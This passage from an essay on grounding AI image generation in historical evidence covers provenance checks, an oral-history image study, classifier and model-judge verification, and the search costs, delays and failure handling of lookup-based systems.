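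A model may not recognize pictures made with its own company's tools either. An AFP report carried by RNZ (2025) describes a fake protest picture that someone made with Gemini and that Gemini then called genuine. But in five tests by NewsGuard, Gemini correctly identified pictures from Nano Banana Pro after NewsGuard had removed their visible watermarks. Gemini may have detected the invisible watermark that Google also embeds, which wouldn't help with pictures from generators that don't use it.

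For historical subjects, checking where a picture came from makes more sense than checking how it looks. News checkers often have to judge hour-old pictures, but a photograph from 1915 may have an archive's catalog number or appear in a book from 1960. A system can prefer such pictures and reject any that it can't trace to before about 2022, when image generators became widely available. This rule would also exclude genuine photographs that an archive digitized only last year, unless the system accepts the archive's own record as evidence. It would not exclude the Columbus portraits, because they are real paintings.

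### From testimony to picture

Even when the source is a recording of someone who was there, much can change before the picture is finished. In *What Gets Lost When Memory Becomes Media?*, Park, Koo and colleagues (2026) studied this with 82 oral-history interviews from diaspora communities. They turned a three-minute segment of each interview into a story and then into six pictures.

They looked for three kinds of loss. The separate memories in an account can merge into one smooth story. Stock images of refugees, such as lone figures, borders and dark rooms, can replace the speaker's own details. The retelling can also distort the facts, the order of events or the speaker's identity.

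They compared two systems that used the same image model. One summarized the testimony as a single story. The other divided it into six scenes, with separate steps for researching the period and checking facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the results from 1 to 5:

| Measure | Single summary | Separate scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Text keeps memories distinct | 1.69 | 4.91 |
| Text contains scenes that a picture can show | 2.62 | 4.82 |
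| Text keeps the order and causes of events | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| Text preserves dates, places, names and relationships | 3.98 | 3.53 |
| Pictures work as a sequence of memories | 3.87 | 4.04 |
| Pictures avoid refugee clichés | 3.45 | 3.78 |
| Pictures keep the main person's appearance consistent | 3.73 | 3.47 |
| Clothes and buildings suit the period and region | 4.07 | 4.05 |

Dividing the testimony into scenes raised the first two text scores by 3.2 and 2.2 points, but the corresponding picture scores by only about 0.2. Park and colleagues conclude that the image model is a bottleneck where most of the improvement in the text is lost. The drop is large, but we can't calculate what share of the improvement was lost because the text and picture scores measure different things.

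The system that researched each period separately drew clothes and buildings no more plausibly than the other system. It was also worse at preserving dates, places and names, even though it had a fact-checking step, perhaps because each extra rewriting step gives the language model another chance to change something. The tie on period detail could also mean that the judge couldn't tell a well-researched picture from a merely plausible one.

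The image model's safety filters blocked pictures for some interviews, and 16 of the 82 had no complete set. If these were mostly accounts of violence, the finished collection would make the speakers' journeys look safer than they were.

All the scores come from a model judge, and Park and colleagues leave evaluation by oral historians and the communities themselves to future work. Their breakdown of how often scenes improved while accuracy fell also adds up to 85 interviews instead of 82. The broad pattern in the text scores is too large for this to matter, but people need to confirm the small differences between the pictures.

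### Checking the finished picture

The last step is to compare the picture with the evidence. What this can catch depends on whether the evidence is right:

| | Picture matches the evidence | Picture doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence is right | A correct picture passes | The check catches an error of rendering |
| Evidence is wrong | A wrong picture passes | The check may reject a correct picture |

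In the railroad example, a picture of an all-white crew would pass the check. If the image model drew Chinese workers despite the prompt, the check would send the picture back for correction.

Suppose the evidence is wrong for 10 percent of requests and the image model makes a mistake in 20 percent of pictures. If a picture is right only when both stages succeed, 28 percent are wrong without a check. Even a perfect check against the same evidence would leave 10 percent wrong, because it could not detect errors in that evidence.

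Face classifiers are poorly suited to approving individual pictures. If FairFace misclassifies one face in five, most correct pictures of eight people would fail, and a system that regenerated until one passed would need about six attempts on average. The system would also tend to keep pictures of people whose faces are typical of their category, because the classifier classifies those most easily.

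Classifiers are more useful for a large batch, because it is possible to correct for a known error rate. If the true share of women is 10 percent and FairFace gets gender right for 97 percent of both men and women, it will label 12.4 percent of the people as women. Rearranging the calculation recovers the true share:

true share = (observed share − 0.03) / (0.97 − 0.03)

This works only if the error rate was measured on similar pictures. A rate from modern photographs may not apply to generated images of soldiers in helmets.

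Model judges can check much more, including clothes, objects and the number of people, but the evidence for their accuracy mostly concerns averages. ORIG validated GPT-5 by comparing its average score for each class with people's. A judge can match an average and still be wrong about individual pictures. If two pictures deserve 80 and 40 percent and the judge gives them 40 and 80, the average is correct, but a system that keeps the higher-scoring picture would keep the wrong one.

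A judge should receive the evidence and answer narrow questions, such as "How many people are sitting at the table?" The answers are easier to verify than a verdict on whether the scene is historically accurate, which the judge may base on its own stored knowledge. A second judge helps most if it makes different mistakes. Two judges that each miss 20 percent of errors will together miss 4 percent if their mistakes are independent, but up to 20 percent if they have learned the same misconceptions.

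Human reviewers have an advantage when they can read the source. They may be close to chance at spotting a synthetic photograph, but a historian would recognize a picture of the Promontory ceremony and know not to treat it as a full record of the workforce. It is best to ask for that review before generating anything, because a publisher that wants 40 pictures of the railroad's workers needs to determine only once who the workers were, and a mistake there would affect all 40.

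Users can also help check the facts if the system shows them what it found. *Rewind and Render* (Lee, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) describes FACT-V, a video generation system that does this. Given a prompt about the chemist Alice Ball, FACT-V identifies her as a person and looks up attributes such as her ethnicity and gender, using web search or a language model. It keeps the facts that would be visible in a video and uses them to rewrite the prompt. The interface then shows the retrieved facts and two videos, one made with them and one without.

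Displaying the facts lets a user notice a wrong one directly instead of inferring it from the finished video. Lee and colleagues report a "notable improvement in factuality" in a small evaluation, but they give no figures and didn't test whether users caught more errors. The display is also harder to interpret because it mixes web search results with facts recalled by a language model, which may have no web page a user can check. Seeing two videos side by side could increase trust in a false fact if the version made with it looks more detailed.

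A more useful display would show each fact beside the passage or picture it came from, give the source's date, and note whether the source states the fact or the system inferred it. For the railroad, it might read: "Workers were white. Inferred from a photograph of the completion ceremony, 1869." Many users would see that this is weak evidence without knowing any railroad history.

Catching an error in the source itself requires a second source with a different origin. Another web page with Russell's photograph wouldn't help, but the Central Pacific's surviving payroll records would. They list Chinese crews who worked on the line, often under the name of a headman or contractor, so they are good evidence that Chinese workers belong in the picture, even though most of the men's own names are missing.

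## What a lookup adds to cost and delay

Every source that a system checks costs money and makes the user wait. A publisher making 40 textbook pictures can ignore a few extra cents and a minute's delay for each one, but a company whose free chatbot makes millions of pictures a month can't.

### The steps of a lookup

A request for a picture of the men who signed the Anglo-Siamese Treaty of 1909 might go through these steps:

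| Step | What it costs | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to search and write queries | Language-model tokens | The user's prompt |
| Search for text | A fee per query | The queries |
| Read the pages | Tokens | The search results |
| Search for portraits | A fee per query | The signers' names |
| Download and inspect the portraits | Tokens | The image results |
| Write the grounded prompt | Tokens | All the evidence |
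| Generate the picture | The image price | The grounded prompt |
| Check the picture | Tokens, and sometimes a second picture | The finished picture |

Independent searches can run at the same time, and so can reading several pages or downloading several portraits. The portrait search has to wait for the text search, because the prompt doesn't contain the signers' names.

Searching for text first can also help when the prompt names its subject. For *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 prompts about things in the news in July 2026. Their trained agent, which reads about a subject before looking for pictures, got a correct picture in the top four results of its first image search for 71.7 percent of prompts. The rate was 54.4 percent for the model they started from, when it wrote an image query straight from the prompt, and 66.0 percent for GPT-5.1.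 Some of the difference may come from the agent's training. The extra wait for a text search is probably less worthwhile for someone like George Washington, whose portraits have been online for decades.

### What Google charges

In October 2026, Google gave developers 5,000 free searches a month and then charged $14 per 1,000, or 1.4 cents each. Google explains in a footnote that one customer request can lead to several search queries, and that it charges for each query. The unit is easy to misread because Google has changed its wording. In May, it offered 5,000 free prompts and then charged for each search query. By August, it was offering 5,000 free "search requests" and charging per 1,000 "requests", which could be mistaken for requests for pictures.

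The new wording may make the free allowance smaller. If each picture takes three queries, an allowance of 5,000 covers 5,000 pictures if Google counts prompts, but only 1,666 if it counts queries. Google doesn't define a "search request" for the allowance, so it is safer to budget for the smaller number. All Gemini 3 and newer models also share the allowance, so a company's chatbot could use it up before its image tool runs any searches.

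Beyond the allowance, three searches cost 4.2 cents. If one request in ten needs them, the average is 0.42 cents per picture. The table compares both figures with Google's prices for one picture of about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels:

| Model | Price of one picture | Three searches, as a share of that price | Average when one request in ten needs three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 3.36 cents | 125% | 12.5% |
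| Nano Banana 2 | 6.7 cents | 63% | 6.3% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 13.4 cents | 31% | 3.1% |

With Nano Banana 2.1, the searches cost more than the picture, but their relative cost falls at higher resolutions. A 4K picture costs 11.3 cents, and three searches add 37 percent to that.

A service that makes 100,000 pictures a month with Nano Banana 2.1 and looks up facts for one in ten would run 30,000 queries, an average of three for each of those pictures. The searches would cost $350 after the free allowance, and generating all the pictures would cost $3,360.

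Google doesn't charge for the retrieved text and pictures as input to Nano Banana 2.1 or Nano Banana 2, though it doesn't promise this for Nano Banana Pro. It does charge for the model's reasoning. At Nano Banana 2.1's rate, 1,000 tokens of reasoning cost 0.75 cents, about half the price of a search.

Other companies price their models differently. *Can Image Generators Hold a Scene Together When Space Is Broken Apart?* (2026) lists a flat price per image for Muse Image 1.0 and token rates for GPT Image 2.6. Its researchers disabled Muse's web and image search, which suggests that search may be on by default.

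### The language model's share of the bill

A developer who builds a separate search agent also pays for its planning and checking. *InfoAgent* (2026) measured these costs for several systems on 200 requests for infographics. One was Gen-Searcher, the trained search model from Feng and colleagues:

| Average per request | Plain generation | Gen-Searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Planning calls | 0 | 2.75 |
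| Searches | 0 | 1.42 |
| Pictures generated or edited | 1 | 1.35 |
| Checks by a model | 0 | 0.90 |
| Cost | 4.0 cents | 19.1 cents |
| Time | 17.8 seconds | 78.4 seconds |

At Google's rate, 1.42 searches cost 2.0 cents. The extra 0.35 images would cost 1.4 cents at the price of plain generation. That leaves nearly 12 of the 15 extra cents for planning and checking. The split is approximate because the researchers used their own price list, but a developer who budgets only for the search fee would badly underestimate the added cost.

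With Gen-Searcher, 22.5 percent of the infographics passed every item on a checklist and had no other serious error, compared with 17.5 percent for plain generation. At 15 cents a request, each additional correct infographic cost about $3. Pictures of people have fewer exact numbers and labels to get right, so the cost could be quite different for them. Every search system in the test received the same prepared evidence, so a system that started with only a prompt might need more searches.

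Token costs depend heavily on how the agent is built. The training sessions that Zhao and colleagues used for ToolArtist averaged about 20,500 tokens. Reading that many once with Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost 1.5 cents, and the price doubles in January 2027. But an agent usually resends the whole history with each call. If the history grows evenly over five calls, the model reads 61,500 tokens in total, which costs 4.6 cents. Google charges a tenth of the normal rate for repeated text that it has cached, which would reduce the total to about 1.8 cents plus a storage fee.

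### How long the user waits

When searches within a round run in parallel, the user waits only for the slowest one:

total delay = planning + each round (slowest search + slowest page + judging the evidence) + writing the prompt + generation + checking

If three searches take 1, 2 and 4 seconds, running them at the same time takes 4 seconds instead of 7. A second round adds more time for searching, reading and judging.

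Gen-Searcher took about a minute longer than plain generation in the infographic test. The standard deviation was 23 seconds, so some users would wait well over a minute and a half. Much of the delay in systems like this can come from the language model. *Generation Navigator* (2026) describes an image agent that took 53.8 seconds per picture when it reasoned in writing. Without that reasoning, it took 22.1 seconds, and its score on the WISE benchmark fell only from 0.90 to 0.88.

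*LLMSeg* (2026), a study of outlining objects in pictures, cites a wait of 2.3 seconds before Gemini 3.7 Flash begins each answer. Five calls in a row would add 11.5 seconds of waiting for answers to begin, even if each answer were short.

Running searches in parallel doesn't always make a system faster. *Question's Gambit* (2026) describes an agent that answers hard text questions, starting with a search for about ten clues at once. In a comparison on 50 questions, this opening stage reduced the average number of later searches from 12.2 to 10.4, but the median delay rose from 59 to 88 seconds.

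For a service that searches selectively, the average delay is

average delay = normal time + share of requests searched × extra time for a search

*DiSCO* (2026) uses this formula for a different kind of search, which tries many wordings of a suspicious prompt. The formula also fits measurements of web search in *AgentIAD* (2025), a system that analyzes images. On brain scans, the system took 2.82 seconds without a search and 3.26 seconds with one, and it searched in 18.2 percent of cases. The formula gives an average of 2.82 + 0.182 × 0.44, or 2.90 seconds, which matches the measured average.

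If a service used Gen-Searcher for one request in ten, nine users in ten would wait about 18 seconds and the other would wait about 78. The average would be 17.8 + 0.1 × 60.6, or about 24 seconds, but hardly anyone would wait that long, so a service should report the two groups separately.

Deciding whether to search also delays every request. If a language model takes 2.3 seconds to decide, the average wait rises to about 26 seconds, and most of the added time falls on requests that need no search. A fixed rule or a small classifier would avoid most of this delay.

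These delays come from research systems. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* describes Nano Banana 2 as a low-latency model but gives no time in seconds, with or without search. A developer can measure the delay search adds by running the same historical prompts with search on and off, and recording the slowest requests as well as the median.

### Searching less often

Lookups for a system that searches on one request in ten cost a tenth as much as for one that always searches. The system may also make better pictures, since unnecessary searches lowered the scores of all three generators that Wang and colleagues tested.

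When the budget limits lookups, some pictures keep errors a search would have fixed. If 12 requests in 100 need a lookup and the budget allows only ten, at least two will go without, even if the system chooses perfectly. It's better to work out how many requests need a lookup before setting the budget.

### Storing facts about past events

The signers of a 1909 treaty won't change, so a system could look them up once, have someone verify the result, and reuse it. It should store each fact with its source and the date it was checked. A developer should also read the search provider's terms before saving its results.

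Retrieval from a local collection can be very fast. *ImageRAGTurbo* (2026) reports that retrieval takes 1.9 milliseconds per picture, and that the whole process takes 116.7 milliseconds, compared with 113.8 for a similar generator without retrieval. Methods that retrieve throughout generation can take longer. In Qi and colleagues' tests of patch retrieval, the version without extra training added 0.22 percent to the time per picture, and the version with extra training added 36 percent. None of these times include building the collection.

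Prepared facts may also produce better results than a live search. On 80 infographic requests in *InfoAgent*, 30 percent of infographics passed the full checklist with evidence researchers had assembled beforehand, 25 percent with evidence the system retrieved itself, and 20 percent when the evidence included conflicting sources. The difference between prepared and retrieved evidence is only four infographics, so it could be chance.

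A store of checked entries saves money only when people ask about the same subjects repeatedly. If checking an entry costs $5 (an invented figure), the store must replace about 120 searches at 4.2 cents each to recover that cost. Many subjects will probably never get that many requests, so it makes sense to start with events that teachers and publishers ask about often and search live for the rest.

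Entries can also become outdated when new research changes what scholars know about the past. An entry on the Viking grave at Birka written before the 2017 DNA study would probably have called the dead person a man. Each entry therefore needs a date for rechecking, especially if scholars are still studying its subject. Li and colleagues also point out that a fixed database can't cover anything introduced after it was built, though this matters less for history than for new products.

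An error in a stored fact affects every picture that uses it. Suppose one lookup in ten finds a wrong fact, and 1,000 people ask for a picture of the same group. If each request gets its own independent lookup, about 100 pictures will be wrong. If one result is stored and reused for all of them, there is a 90 percent chance that no pictures will be wrong because of the lookup and a 10 percent chance that all of them will be. The expected number of wrong pictures is the same, but a stored mistake about the Central Pacific's workers could end up in every textbook a publisher makes that year.

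Separate lookups can also repeat the same error, because they tend to find the same popular page. The store at least gives an editor one place to correct it. The store should also record which pictures used each entry, so that the publisher can find and replace the affected pictures.

### Fewer searches, or none

Using one search instead of three saves 2.8 cents, and it saves time if the searches would have run one after another. But with one search, the system can't look up facts that depend on an earlier answer, like the signers' portraits, and it may lack the second source needed to catch a mistake. For composition alone, one good search may be enough, since the first round produced most of the benefit in ORIG's tests.

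Li and colleagues' text search tool accepts up to three queries per call, which saves planning calls and waiting, but Google would still charge for each query as a separate search.

A system that cuts back on searches shouldn't cut back on reading too. In *Question's Gambit*, the agent still got 79 questions wrong. The search results lacked the right document for only 3 of them. For another 44, the document appeared but the agent never looked at it. Reading two more results from the same search could be a better use of money than a new query, at least for questions like these.

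Pictures of the same subject can share one lookup. Google sells Nano Banana 2.1 pictures for 1.68 cents each if a developer submits them as a batch, but it lists no price for searches within a batch. A publisher could look up the railroad workers in an ordinary request, check the facts, and submit 40 finished prompts as a batch. Three searches and 40 batch pictures would cost about 71 cents plus a charge for some tokens, while 40 separate requests with three searches each would cost $3.02. As with a stored entry, though, one wrong fact would affect all 40 pictures.

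A developer can also run the search on an older language model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google allows 1,500 free prompts with search a day and then charges 3.5 cents per prompt, apparently regardless of the number of queries. Beyond the free allowances, this is cheaper than the newer rate when a prompt leads to three or more queries. But newer models are better and may find and summarize the evidence more accurately.

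Having the model recall facts instead of searching for them avoids search fees. A 300-token answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash costs about a tenth of a cent, and the user waits for one short call. In tests by Wan and colleagues, recalled facts did about as well as retrieved ones on gender but worse on race. Recalled facts also give the user no source to check, and the model may repeat a misconception it learned in training. They are a reasonable choice for a decorative picture of an all-male diplomatic delegation, but a poor one for a textbook picture of a colonial militia.

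### When a search fails

A search can time out, return an error, or find a page that won't load, even when a record exists. A system that mistakes such a failure for a missing record might tell the user that nobody knows who the nurses were, or save "no information" in its store and never search again.

Retrying a search fixes many temporary failures. If each search fails 2 percent of the time, a request that needs three searches has about a 6 percent chance of at least one failure. Retrying each failed search once would reduce that to about 0.1 percent if failures were independent. They usually aren't, because an outage affects every search at once, so a system also needs a time limit. With a limit of 5 seconds per attempt and one retry, three parallel searches can delay the user by at most 10 seconds.

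Existing systems handle some of these failures. Zhao and colleagues' text search tries other pages if needed, and their image search drops results it can't download. If none of the pictures fits, Li and colleagues' agent searches for text again and then tries a more specific image query. It can make at most eight tool calls, which prevents an endless search.

A spending limit works like a time limit. *InfoAgent* estimated from its logs what would happen if each system stopped before any call that would exceed its budget and returned its latest usable picture. Gen-Searcher's infographics passed the full checklist 19.5 percent of the time with a budget of 10 cents and 22.5 percent with 20 cents. Stopping early lost some of the benefit of searching, but the results were still slightly better than plain generation.

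If the search fails completely, the system can fall back on a stored entry, then on recalled facts, then on the original prompt. It should tell the user which one it used. Users are most likely to be misled when a product advertises searched facts, because they will assume that every picture has a source. Google's search tool returns the sources it used, so a developer can check for them and label any picture that has none.

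When a lookup fails for a textbook or news story, it is usually better to report the failure and offer to try again than to publish a guess. For a casual picture, the system can generate the image straight away. If the system decided to search, the prompt probably names a documented group, so the system can still leave out the diversity instruction, which would be more likely to introduce an error than to fix one.
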